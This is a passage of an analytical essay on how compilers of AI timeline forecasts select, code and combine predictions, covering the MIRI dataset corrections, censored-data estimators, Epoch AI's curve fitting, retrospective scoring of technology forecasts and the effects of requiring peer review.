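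The choice of coding mattered more than the cleaning. On the revised entries, AI Impacts' coding put the mean 21 years later than Armstrong's, and the median three or seven years later, depending on which of the two years one uses. Removing repeats and duplicates still mattered, even with the median unchanged, because they had made the collection look like 95 separate pieces of evidence when it held far fewer.

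### Do predictions cluster 15 to 25 years ahead?

The dataset is best known for the finding that people tend to predict AI about 15 to 25 years from when they are speaking. Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, or 34 of 95 (36%) overall. They mention the common explanation that this distance is convenient, because forecasters get credit for working on something that will soon matter and nobody can prove them wrong during their careers.

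If people had spread their predictions evenly over the next fifty years, about 20% would have fallen in any ten-year band, so the coded data do show a cluster. But Armstrong chose the band after seeing the data. He had set out to check a stereotype that new technologies are always 20 to 30 years away, found that the histogram didn't quite fit it, and noticed that 15 to 25 years fitted better. The fullest of several bands will look like a cluster more often than a band chosen in advance. Armstrong and Sotala call the expert figure "weak evidence" of a preference for the 15-to-25-year range.

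The coding may have helped to produce the hump. If a coder treats a deadline as a range and takes its midpoint, "within thirty years" becomes 15 years away and "within fifty years" becomes 25. Halving any deadline of 30 to 50 years therefore puts it in the 15-to-25-year band, and speakers naturally choose round numbers like 30 and 50. Armstrong decided such cases individually, so finding out how many he halved would require a recount of the original statements.

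Repeated predictions could have the same effect. Kurzweil, who appears in the original dataset more than once, called his 2029 date for the Turing test a consistent prediction. Each time he repeated it between 2004 and 2013, the date was 16 to 25 years away. Those repeats would count as evidence that AI is always about twenty years off, although he had not changed his date.

AI Impacts did not rerun the original analysis on its revised data. One reason it gave was that most of the findings depended on judgement, such as whether a difference was "visible", so a new result could reflect a different judge as much as different data. The closest thing to a rerun is Armstrong's own recount, reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016). Using the earliest likely years, he found that 36% of predictions were 10 to 25 years ahead. The share ranged from 13% to 54% across groups of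 forecasters.

The 36% matches the 2012 figure, but it now covers predictions of 10 to 25 years instead of 16 to 25. The share predicting 16 to 25 years must be lower than 36% if anyone predicted 10 to 15. Armstrong still saw a clear tendency to predict 10 to 25 years ahead in every group but one, though he warned that the data were "incredibly sparse". His percentages imply that about 21 of just under 60 predictions fell in that band. The hump seems to remain after the revision, but it is weaker and less precise.

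Testing the stronger claim that AI has always been twenty years away requires predictions from many periods. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports a correlation of only 0.13 between the year of a prediction and the predicted number of years until AI. Predictions from before and after 2000 have similar distributions. The largest gap between the two groups, in the share predicting AI within any given number of years, is about 15 percentage points, which could easily arise by chance. But most of the predictions come from a decade or two, so these results are weak evidence about long-run trends. The six predictions from before 1980 gave noticeably shorter times until AI than the rest.

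A constant distance wouldn't prove that forecasters were biased, either. AI Impacts points out that some reasonable views about AI look the same after time passes. For example, suppose someone thinks that AI has a 3% chance of arriving in any year in which it hasn't arrived yet. The median wait is the number of years $t$ for which

$$(1 - 0.03)^t = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

which is about 23 years. If a decade passes without AI, the same person will still put the median 23 years away. One can object that this forecaster has learned nothing from ten years of research, but the steady 23 years is not a sign of wishful thinking.

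### Failed predictions compared with all predictions

Armstrong and Sotala also compared the distances of the 15 predictions that had already failed with those of the whole dataset. They found that the two distributions looked alike and inferred that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors as the failed ones.

AI Impacts objects that this comparison has a selection bias, because short predictions fail first. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. By the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed: three ten-year predictions, two twenty-year and one thirty-year. Ten-year predictions make up half of the failures but only a third of all the predictions, even though forecasters made the same predictions each time.

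For the full set of predictions to match the failed ones, forecasters in 2010 would have to behave very differently from earlier ones, adding, say, six ten-year predictions, three twenty-year predictions and no thirty-year ones. A match is therefore evidence that recent forecasters differ from earlier ones, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred. The bias would be small if most predictions looked only a few years ahead and the gaps between predictions were much longer. In the MIRI dataset, the predictions look around twenty years ahead and the gaps are also around twenty years.

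Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion may still be partly right for another reason. AI Impacts directly compared predictions from before and after 2000 and found them similar, so if the methods behind the earlier ones were poor, that is some reason to doubt the later ones.

Armstrong and Sotala's finding against the Maes-Garreau law held up better. Under this law, people predict that AI will arrive around the end of their own lives. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the speaker's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of it. AI Impacts, using revised entries and its own coding, found a correlation of −0.017 between a speaker's age and the predicted wait. If the law were true, the correlation would be strongly negative, because older speakers would predict much shorter waits.

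### Experts and non-experts

The paper's other famous finding, that expert predictions look just like those of non-experts, came from a spreadsheet error. Grace noticed that the public dataset has eight labels for how someone arrived at a prediction, such as "causal model", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority", but doesn't divide people into experts and non-experts. The "expert authority" label appears on 62 entries, which is the number of experts in the paper, and the remaining 33 match the number of non-experts. Sotala suggested that the error came from reading this label as a record of who was an expert, and he and Armstrong agreed that the finding rested on the error.

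The "expert" label seems to cover both experts who offered only their own intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts thought. The other 33 entries mix experts who gave a model or an argument with non-experts who didn't defer to experts. Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, who both work on AI, were counted as non-experts, while Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the disputed *Life* article about Minsky, was counted as an expert.

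Kurzweil, Good, Moravec and the AI researchers Rodney Brooks and Jürgen Schmidhuber each appear both with the label and without it. These repeats account for a little over 10% of the data. The revision removed them, which prevents the paper from comparing people with themselves but doesn't correct the labels.

Grace saw only about ten entries that were obviously in the wrong group, so the label has some connection to expertise, and a large difference between experts and non-experts might still have appeared. She nevertheless thinks the result is weak evidence about experts. That seems right, since nobody had checked the expertise of the other 85 or so entries and she considered about 30 of the 95 dubious for other reasons. The finding could still be true, but this comparison does not support it. Grace lacked the time to classify everyone and repeat the comparison, and published the correction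 so that people would stop relying on the result. AI Impacts' rougher grouping by field suggests that different kinds of forecaster give different dates.

Armstrong and Sotala found that predictions resting on expert authority look much like those resting on anything else. Grace doesn't find this surprising, because whether someone mentions their reasons on a particular occasion is fairly random. Kurzweil's predicted date, for example, hardly depends on whether he mentions trends in computer hardware when he gives it.

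### How people cite the findings in 2026

Both findings are still cited. Sarma and colleagues, in their 2026 report for the research organisation RAND, write that early expert surveys revealed "a persistent 15-to-25-year horizon bias", meaning that experts put AGI about two decades away whenever someone asks. They cite the 2014 paper on famous predictions that Armstrong and Sotala wrote with ÓhÉigeartaigh. But the clustering result came from the MIRI dataset, which is mainly public statements, and the few survey summaries in it were among the entries that AI Impacts removed.

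Surveys don't show a persistent horizon of 15 to 25 years. The median answer to Michie's 1972 questionnaire was 50 years. In the surveys by Grace and her colleagues, the combined forecast for HLMI was 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and about 18 in December 2024. The last two fall within the range because the forecast date moved from 2061 to 2042. With a constant horizon, the date would have moved eight years later over the same period. Sarma and colleagues note that the 2023 result falls within the range and leave open whether progress in AI has broken the pattern, but the earlier surveys give little reason to think the pattern existed.

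Elsewhere in the report they quote the 2012 conclusion that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions", but don't mention the correction, which was then ten years old. Large language models drafted most of the report's text, and each co-author checked every reference. Checking a reference can confirm that Armstrong and Sotala wrote those words without revealing that they later accepted that the comparison with non-experts was a mistake.

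## Requiring a date, a probability and a definition

The analysis of the original MIRI collection excluded 162 of its 257 predictions because they could not be read as timelines for human-level AI. Most compilers similarly drop forecasts that lack a year, a probability or a definition of the milestone.

Compilers have practical reasons for requiring a date, a probability and a definition. They can't average "2040" with "not any time soon", and they can't compare two dates without knowing whether both refer to the same milestone. Anyone who wants to score the forecasts later also has to know what each forecaster predicted, by when and how confidently.

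Forecasters often leave out the probability. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that most of the forecasting exercises he had seen gave little or no sign of how confident the forecasters were. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they were 50% sure of each, but overconfident if they were 90% sure. Words such as "likely" are a poor substitute for a number. In his notes for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser repeats a story that the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy the 1961 plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of three to one against, but Kennedy took them much more positively. A compiler who converts such a phrase into a percentage can make the same mistake.

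Vague milestones cause similar trouble. One 1964 forecast was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count, or one that beat people at chess. *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) suggests that most past AI forecasts did badly because their targets were much less specific than performance at chess. It cites Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards and correctly predicted that one would surpass Garry Kasparov in 1997. This is only one famous success, but it shows why compilers like well-defined milestones. However, the easiest milestones to define are narrow ones, and nobody can work out from chess ratings when AGI will arrive.

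### What each requirement removes

The requirements don't all shift the combined forecast in the same direction. A 2024 review by Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI scenarios, lists forecasts by 13 people. Ten gave a year or a range of years. The other three are sceptics. The economist Robin Hanson said only that human-level AI was at least a century away. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gave no date, and the review lists both as "Distant (unspecified)".

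Convergence Analysis observes that sceptics have often declined to offer their own predictions. They may still have thought about the subject. In a 2021 paper, for example, Mitchell sets out four fallacies behind the belief that advanced AI is close. Someone who thinks the field still lacks an essential idea has no trend to extrapolate, and may reasonably refuse to name a year.

Applying the requirements one after another to the 13 forecasts gives an estimate of each one's effect. The table uses the midpoint of each range and takes a deadline as the date. The first row places the three sceptics after everyone else.

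| What each entry must contain | People left | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | About 2035 |
| A year or a range of years | 10 | About 2033 |
| Also a probability | 4 | About 2038 |
| Also a year with a 50% chance | 3 | 2040 |
| Also a milestone that the review defines | 2 | 2050 |

Requiring a date removes the sceptics and moves the median about two years earlier. Requiring a probability then moves it about five years later, because it removes several people who expected AI soon but gave no probability. They include Altman, Kurzweil and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Only Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, meet every requirement.

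With so few people, one different entry could change any of these medians by years, so the order of the changes is more informative. Requiring only a date tends to remove sceptics and keep confident company leaders. Requiring a probability as well removes many of those leaders too.

Convergence Analysis keeps all 13 people in its table, but its later comparisons focus on median predictions. LeCun and Mitchell have no medians, so they can't be part of its finding that most recent medians lie 10 to 40 years ahead.

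### What Epoch AI left out

Epoch AI's review of forecasts of transformative AI covers both explicit models and personal judgements. It included forecasts that their authors had explained in more detail and that were easy to summarise as probabilities. Forecasts by individuals had to be both explicit and influential, so fame still had some effect on selection.

Epoch AI names two works that this rule excluded. It left out AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, which it considered less well explained. It also left out economist David Roodman's *Modelling the Human Trajectory*, an influential model of long-run economic growth, because it contained no explicit forecast of AI.

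Epoch AI's combined median for personal and group judgements was 2045. Adding another forecast would have moved that date towards the new forecast's own median, whatever weight Epoch AI gave it. Kokotajlo was known for expecting AGI well before 2045, so leaving him out probably made the result somewhat later. The size of the change would depend on his probabilities, which Epoch AI doesn't report, and on the weight its staff would have given him.

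Roodman's case is less straightforward, because a growth model gives a date for AI only if one assumes that AI will cause the growth. But Epoch AI included a similar model, which estimates when the world economy will next jump to a much faster mode of production, and noted that it needs an extra estimate of how likely TAI is to cause the jump. A compiler could have made the same estimate for Roodman's model. The combined median for models was 2089, so including his would have made the result earlier if, with that estimate, it gave TAI a better than even chance of arriving by that year. A predicted surge in growth by mid-century, with AI as the likely cause, would have met that condition.

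Epoch AI was stricter about probabilities than about definitions. One forecast in its review, by the forecasting team Samotsvety, concerns a system that can pass a demanding Turing test against a person in the top 5% who has access to experts. A model in the same review estimates when simulating an entire human brain will be possible, and doesn't directly forecast TAI. Epoch AI warns that combining forecasts of slightly different things makes the result less reliable. Requiring one definition would have left it with far fewer forecasts to combine.

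### Keeping forecasts that give only a bound

Hanson's forecast is censored, since "at least a century" sets a lower bound without giving a date. Compilers often drop such forecasts, but they can instead keep them as lower bounds. Suppose three forecasters give median years of 2030, 2040 and 2050, a fourth says "not before 2080" and a fifth says "not before 2100". Dropping the last two gives a median of 2040. Keeping them gives a median of 2050, the third of the five entries.

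The compiler doesn't need to know how far beyond 2080 and 2100 the last two medians lie, because both are after 2050. Calculating a mean would require the exact year of each.

Michie's survey shows the effect of dropping such answers. Without the 26 people who answered "more than 50 years", the share who expected human-level AI within 20 years rises from 27% to 46%. The median happens to stay at 50 years because so many respondents chose 50 years.

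Simple counting works if all the bounds are later than the median. If some are earlier, the compiler can use the Kaplan-Meier estimator, a method from survival analysis. Medical researchers use it when some patients leave a trial before the event under study, so that the researchers know only that those patients survived up to a certain time. For forecasts, the event is reaching a forecaster's median year. The share of forecasters whose median is later than year $t$ is

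$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right),$$

where $d_i$ is the number of forecasters who gave $t_i$ as their median and $n_i$ is the number still under consideration just before that year. A forecaster drops out of $n_i$ after reaching their stated date or bound.

Suppose the fourth forecaster had said "not before 2035" instead of "not before 2080". The calculation goes as follows:

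- In 2030, one of five forecasters reaches their median, so $S = 4/5 = 0.80$.
- After 2035, the fourth forecaster drops out, which leaves three.
- In 2040, one of those three reaches their median, so $S = 0.80 \times 2/3 = 0.53$.
- In 2050, one of the remaining two does, so $S = 0.53 \times 1/2 = 0.27$.

The share first falls below half in 2050, so that is the median. Dropping the two bounds or treating them as exact dates would give 2040.

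The estimator in effect divides the fourth forecaster's weight equally among the three people who remain after 2035. This assumes that someone who says "not before 2035" resembles the people with later dates. The equivalent assumption is often reasonable in a clinical trial, if patients leave for reasons unrelated to their health, but it is less reasonable here because forecasters choose their own bounds. Someone who says "not before 2035" to rebut a company's claim may expect AI much later than that, and then the Kaplan-Meier median is still too early.

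Turnbull's estimator extends the idea to ranges and deadlines. It could use the pairs of dates that AI Impacts recorded for the MIRI statements, including pairs with one date missing. Suppose the five statements are 2030, 2040, 2060, "between 2035 and 2065" and "not before 2050". The range includes 2040 and 2060, so the compiler begins by giving each date half of that forecaster's weight. "Not before 2050" is compatible only with 2060, so 2060 receives all of that forecaster's weight.

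At this point 2040 has a weight of 1.5 and 2060 has 2.5. The compiler splits the range forecaster's weight again in that proportion, recalculates the totals and repeats until they stop changing. The forecaster's weight ends up one third on 2040 and two thirds on 2060. This gives 2030 and 2040 a combined 47% of the total weight, so the median is 2060. If the compiler had dropped the range and the bound, the median would have been 2040.

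This example also shows that the method is weak when there are few entries. The answer "not before 2050" counts as a forecast of 2060 only because nobody else gave a later date. With more late forecasts, some of its weight would move to them.

Both methods estimate how forecasters' medians are distributed, not the probability that AI will have arrived by a certain year. Neither method can include LeCun or Mitchell, because a forecaster who says only that AI is distant has given no bound. The compiler can still calculate the median twice, once without such forecasters and once with all of them placed last, as in the first two rows of the table above. If more than half the entries in the second calculation are bounds or undated doubts, the compiler may be able to say only that the median falls after the latest named date.

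### Filling in missing probabilities

Compilers can also keep an incomplete forecast by estimating the missing values. Epoch AI wanted each forecaster's probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and the years by which they put the chance at 10%, 50% and 90%. When a forecaster had given other points, Epoch AI fitted a gamma distribution to them and read the missing numbers from the curve.

In 2021, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Epoch AI fitted its curve to the last two estimates and ignored the first. The resulting entry gives a 24% chance by 2030, although Karnofsky had said only that the chance was more than 10% by 2036.

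The shape of the gamma distribution explains the high early figure. Its density at time $t$ is proportional to

$$t^{\,k-1}e^{-t/\theta},$$

where $k$ sets the shape and $\theta$ the scale. Two points are enough to fix both. Counting from 2022, Karnofsky's forecast reaches 50% after 38 years but only two thirds after 78. A gamma curve can rise that slowly in later decades only if it has a long tail, which requires a $k$ of about 0.5. When $k$ is below 1, the density is highest at the very start. The fitted curve therefore makes TAI more likely in the first year than in any later one, which Karnofsky never suggested.

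Refitting the curve from 2022 reproduces Epoch AI's 24% for 2030 and gives about 32% for 2036. That is strictly consistent with "more than 10%", but few people who believed the chance was 32% would describe it that way. Epoch AI's entry also reaches 10% in 2024. In its table, Convergence Analysis coded the same statement as exactly 10% by 2036. A straight line from zero in 2022 to that point gives about 6% by 2030, a quarter of Epoch AI's figure. Since Karnofsky gave 10% as a minimum, his real view may have been between the two estimates.

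Epoch AI says that filling in values is partly subjective and that it expects the results to misrepresent forecasters' beliefs "in some important ways". It repeats the warning for Karnofsky's entry, where it also says that it ignored the 2036 figure. A reader who sees only the main table could still mistake the 24% for Karnofsky's own estimate.

The median in Karnofsky's entry is sound, because he gave 2060 himself, but the numbers at the two ends are invented, including 2241 as the year by which the probability reaches 90%. Cotra's personal forecast has the same problem at the late end. Convergence Analysis lists four points for her, the latest being 60% by 2050, but Epoch AI's entry rises to 97% by 2100. That leaves a 3% chance that TAI arrives after this century or never, though she had given no figure for that.

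### Scoring old technology forecasts

Researchers can't score AGI forecasts yet, but they had to impose similar requirements when they scored old forecasts about other technologies.

Carie Mullins, an analyst at the consultancy Tauri Group, completed one of the largest such studies for the US Department of Defense in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), each forecast needed a technology, a predicted event, a time frame and wording clear enough to compare with later evidence. A statement such as "robotics will become more important" would not qualify, because almost anything that happened afterwards could seem to confirm it.

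Mullins later ran a second study for Open Philanthropy, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), which included only forecasts at least ten years ahead, on subjects such as population and energy as well as technology. Mullins required each forecast to have a clear time frame, a date old enough to check, an identifiable forecasting method and sufficiently specific language.

| Stage | 2012 study | 2018 study |
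|---|---|---|
| Documents used | 300 | 16 |
| Forecasts extracted | 2,279 | 769 |
| Suitable for assessment | 2,092 | 761 |
| Checked against later events | 1,055 | 435 |
| Share of extracted forecasts checked | 46% | 57% |

In the 2018 study, only eight forecasts seem to have failed the requirements. This number is misleadingly small because the analysts applied their criteria before extracting any forecasts, so most vague forecasts never entered the count of 769, and nobody knows how many there were. The largest recorded loss came later, when the analysts left more than 300 suitable forecasts unchecked because they lacked time or reliable information.

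Muehlhauser had also favoured documents whose authors seemed to have made a substantial effort, expressed different degrees of confidence and written for a serious audience. Even a perfect success rate for such documents would be weak evidence of how often forecasts in interviews come true.

Mullins counted a forecast as successful if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. By this test, 152 of the 435 checked forecasts (35%) succeeded.

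The missing results make that figure very uncertain. The success rate for the 761 suitable forecasts could be anywhere from 20%, if all 326 unchecked ones failed, to 63%, if they all succeeded. The true rate is probably nearer the middle of that range, but there is no strong reason to expect exactly 35%. It may be easier to find a record of an event than proof that it didn't happen, in which case the checked forecasts contain too large a share of successes.

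The effect of leaving out vague forecasts is harder to predict. People who give exact figures may have better data, so dropping the rest could make forecasters look more accurate than they were. But a generous judge would mark many vague forecasts as correct, and leaving those out lowers the success rate. Luu's *Futurist predictions*, which scores well-known futurists, leaves one unrated who might have raised the success rate and another who might have lowered it. John Naisbitt's predictions were too vague to score, but Luu thought his broad picture of the future was probably more accurate than those of almost all the others. Buckminster Fuller made too few predictions to rate, and the ones Luu could judge did very badly.

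Most forecasts that met the requirements still needed interpretation. Only 22% of those checked in the 2018 study needed none. One awkward case was a 1964 forecast that by 1984 the military would be using a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament". The bazooka had existed since 1942, so the analysts suspected they had misunderstood the prediction.

Requiring every forecast to be about the date of an event caused further mistakes. A 1978 forecast said that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The actual figure was reasonably close, at 58.5%. But the analysts treated the forecast as a claim about when employment would first reach 55.2%, and marked it wrong because the figure had reached 55% in 1985, just outside the allowed margin.

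Negative forecasts fit this scheme even less well. One was that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, the same kind of claim as "no AGI before 2080". The fusion forecast gives no date for an event, but Mullins's method treated it as if it did. In his notes for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser says that many such forecasts received a timing error of zero, and he advises against drawing major conclusions from the study. He thinks the collected forecasts may still be useful to someone who judges them differently.

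A book's forecasting record can look much better or worse depending on which predictions a researcher extracts. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000* in 1967. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) judged about 80% of the book's forecasts in computing and communications to be correct, but less than about half of those in other fields. Muehlhauser (2017) points out that Albright used the book's list of 100 predictions, which may be its easiest part to evaluate. In 2018, Mullins checked 32 forecasts from the book and counted 12 successes, or 38%. She used different forecasts and a stricter rule about timing, so the two results don't contradict each other, but neither describes the whole book.

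The studies agree more about forecasting methods than about overall accuracy. Both the 2012 and 2018 studies found that quantitative methods did better. In the 2018 study, 48% of forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded, compared with 16% of those based on expert opinion. The 16% figure is weak evidence against experts, because almost all of those forecasts came from a single 1964 report. The 2012 study found that shorter-term forecasts were more accurate, but the 2018 study found no clear difference between horizons of 10 years, 11 to 20 years and more than 20 years.

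In the earlier defence work, Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. If the same is true of AI, a compiler who requires a date from every expert is asking for the part of the forecast that experts are worse at, and excluding experts who predict only whether something will happen.

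## Requiring peer review and leaving out non-academic forecasts

Another common rule is to accept only peer-reviewed work, which other researchers have assessed for a journal or conference before publication. This excludes grey literature, such as reports, preprints and blog posts, where most of the AI forecasts that people quote appear.

### Why a compiler might insist on peer review

Reviewers read a paper before the public does and usually gain nothing from its conclusion. AI forecasting would benefit from more of this independent checking. Sarma and colleagues report that single teams or individuals typically produce the influential forecasting models. Independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce their results, find coding errors or test other assumptions.

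In April 2025 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over its own development within a few years. Eight months later the group replaced the model behind it with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later. A significant part of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less in the years before coding is fully automated. The group found and announced this itself, but by then the first version was famous. A reviewer might have asked before publication how much the date depended on the assumed speedup.

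Reviewers also expect a paper to explain its methods. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the wording of its main questions and explains how the researchers combined the answers. It also reports how much the answers depended on the form of the question. The half of respondents who gave the probability of HLMI by certain years put it 34 years away, while the other half, who gave the year by which HLMI would reach certain probabilities, put it 17 years away. The combined date of 2047 doesn't show this difference, and a forecast made in an interview rarely comes with comparable detail about methods.

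A journal article also stays the same, whereas web pages change. AI Impacts keeps editing its dataset of public statements, and the AI Futures Project added a clarification to its December 2025 post a month later. If two compilers read different versions of a page, they can't check each other's coding.

Finally, the rule keeps out most forecasts from companies with an interest in the answer. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI systems to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. An early date helps an AI company raise money and recruit staff. A compiler who requires peer review can exclude the forecast without judging Anthropic's motives. The rule also leaves the compiler less freedom to drop forecasts they dislike, which may be the best argument for it.

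### What reviewers can check

Reviewers of an AGI forecast can check the arithmetic, the wording of the questions, the choice of respondents and whether the conclusions follow from the data, but they can't compare the forecast with what happened. For a survey, these checks cover most of the paper's claims, because those claims are about what the respondents believe.

Peer review can check only part of a model-based forecast. Cotra's biological anchors model depends on an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs, and published estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Sarma and colleagues note that even modest changes to the model's assumptions about biological efficiency can move the forecast date by decades. A reviewer can insist that the modeller show how much the date depends on such assumptions, but has no data to determine which values are right.

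Careful peer review doesn't make a survey's dates consistent with each other, either. The unexplained gap between tasks and occupations was even wider in the 2023 survey than in the next one, with HLMI at 2047 and the automation of all occupations at 2116. Both dates passed review, so a compiler who requires peer review still has to choose between two answers 69 years apart. In its *FAQ* on the surveys, AI Impacts defends their methods at length but still sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

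Reviewers also miss mistakes. Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts and non-experts, which was based on a spreadsheet error, appeared in a book from the academic publisher Springer, but the correction was published on AI Impacts' website. A compiler who accepts only formal publications would therefore find the comparison without its correction.

The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues went through peer review and still repeated the mistaken finding. At one point it also misdefines HLMI in the 2023 survey as machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is wording from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. The 2023 survey's definition covers every task, so it is much harder to meet.

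Peer review by itself is a reason to trust that a paper reports its forecast properly, which is different from trusting the forecast date. For now, only nearer milestones can show whether peer-reviewed AI forecasts come true more often than unreviewed ones. A fair test would compare reviewed and unreviewed forecasts of the same event, made at about the same time. Simply comparing journal forecasts with blog forecasts would mix up the effect of review with differences in date, method and milestone. AI Impacts' scoring of the 2016 survey can't show whether review improves accuracy, because it covers researchers' answers to one survey and has no unreviewed group for comparison.

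### What the rule removes

Sarma and colleagues began with the main frameworks they knew as specialists and worked outwards. They say their report is not a systematic review, which searches by a stated procedure and accounts for everything it finds. They explain that most of the forecasting literature is in research organisations' blogs, online forums, prediction platforms and independently published analyses, and little is in indexed journals. Their approach favours famous forecasts and familiar authors, but a search limited to journals would have missed several of the works they consider most influential.

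Their reference list shows where some of the best-known forecasts appeared.

| Forecast | How it reaches a date | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors (2020, updated 2022) | Compares available computation with estimates for the brain | Two online forums |
| Davidson's takeoff model (2023) | Models AI speeding up AI research | Open Philanthropy's website |
| AI 2027 and its updates (from 2025) | Combines a scenario with timeline models | The group's website and newsletter |
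| Metaculus | Pools volunteers' forecasts | A live website |
| METR's time horizons (from 2025) | Extrapolates the length of task that AI can complete | A preprint, then web updates |
| AI Impacts' 2023 survey | Averages researchers' probabilities | A preprint, then a journal |

The list gives a journal version only for the survey. The time horizon work by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, is harder to classify. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human professional takes, that it completes with a 50% success rate. A conference or journal can accept a preprint after it is posted, so a compiler would have to check the paper's current status. Even if the paper had been accepted, reviewers would have assessed the original measurements and trend, not the figures METR has since posted for newer systems.

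Tom Davidson's model has the kind of structure that reviewers usually want to test. It estimates the length of "takeoff", the time from human-level AI to systems far beyond it. The inputs include how readily AI can replace human researchers, how fast hardware gets cheaper and how fast training becomes more efficient. Partial automation speeds up research, and faster research brings more automation, so the estimate depends heavily on how much of the research AI can do and how soon, which is very uncertain. Sarma and colleagues say that neither this model nor Cotra's has had systematic independent replication or adversarial testing.

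A peer-review requirement excludes exactly the models that people worry are unchecked, but it also excludes much of the work that checks them. Critics published detailed responses to Cotra's report in 2021 and 2022, and anyone assessing the report has to read them wherever they appeared.

Leaving out forecasts that are non-academic or not peer-reviewed probably makes the combined forecast later. According to Sarma and colleagues, prediction markets and models based on computation now give central estimates in the 2030s, compared with 2047 for the 2023 survey. Part of that difference comes from Metaculus using a less demanding definition of AGI than many other sources do.

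The rule also excludes sceptics, but this doesn't necessarily make the resulting date earlier. LeCun wrote on social media in October 2024 that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", and added that it could take much longer. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called AGI "a decade away" in 2025. Both men were arguing against shorter forecasts, but a decade from when they spoke is still well before the survey's date of 2047, so removing them along with the optimists moves the result even closer to 2047.

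### Forecasts from companies and investors

Some analysts treat investment as a forecast. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta planned to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. The most ambitious project of the 1980s AI boom, a knowledge base called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade. Sarma and colleagues list investment among the more reliable signals of where the industry thinks AI is heading, because the companies lose money if they are wrong.

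A company's spending is much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive. Suppose a company can spend $100 billion on data centres that will earn it $2 trillion if AGI arrives within five years and nothing otherwise. The investment breaks even if the chance of AGI in that time is 5%. A company that puts the chance at 10% should go ahead, even though it thinks AGI will probably take longer. A compiler who codes the spending as a median forecast of five years records a 50% chance of AGI by then, when the company's own estimate is 10%.

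Competition makes the spending even harder to interpret. A company may build data centres because it fears what would happen if a rival reached AGI first, regardless of when it thinks AGI is most likely to arrive. Sarma and colleagues add that the companies spending the most are often the ones predicting the earliest dates, so the forecasts and the investment support each other. A compiler who counts both counts the same belief twice.

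Requiring peer review is a clumsy way to deal with these interests, because employees of AI companies can publish in journals and academics with no financial stake can write blogs. People with a stake can also influence sources that don't carry a company's name. Sarma and colleagues warn, for example, that wealthy traders could move the price in a prediction market with few participants.

The rule may also favour one side of a disagreement among researchers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from universities and leading AI companies in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that AI could set off explosive growth by improving itself. If academics also expect AGI later, a collection drawn mostly from academic authors will give later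 dates than one that also includes company researchers. The interviews are only suggestive, since the sample was small and scepticism about explosive growth doesn't imply any particular year for AGI.

The split may reflect the same mix of optimism and expertise found among people who work on AGI projects. Company staff also have private evidence, because their employers hold the most informative data on how much AI already contributes to AI research, such as internal productivity figures.

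### How long publication takes

AI Impacts ran its 2023 survey from 5 to 24 October. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* came out about ten weeks later, on 5 January 2024, and the journal version appeared in October 2025. Both gave 2047 as the date for HLMI, which VentureBeat had already reported from the preprint. Peer review may have improved other parts of the paper, but a compiler who waited for it would have got the same headline figure 21 months after the preprint.

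Earlier surveys took a similar time to be published. The journal version of the 2023 paper cites nine earlier publications of expert surveys and gives the year of each survey. Three were published in the same year as the survey, one the next year, four two years later, and one three or four years later. The median delay is two years, but this is approximate because it is calculated from calendar years.

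Journals don't cause all of the delay. AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024, and the results came out 21 months later, in September 2026. At the end of October 2025, AI Impacts still described them as "coming soon", so for at least the first ten months a compiler couldn't have included the results even by accepting preprints.

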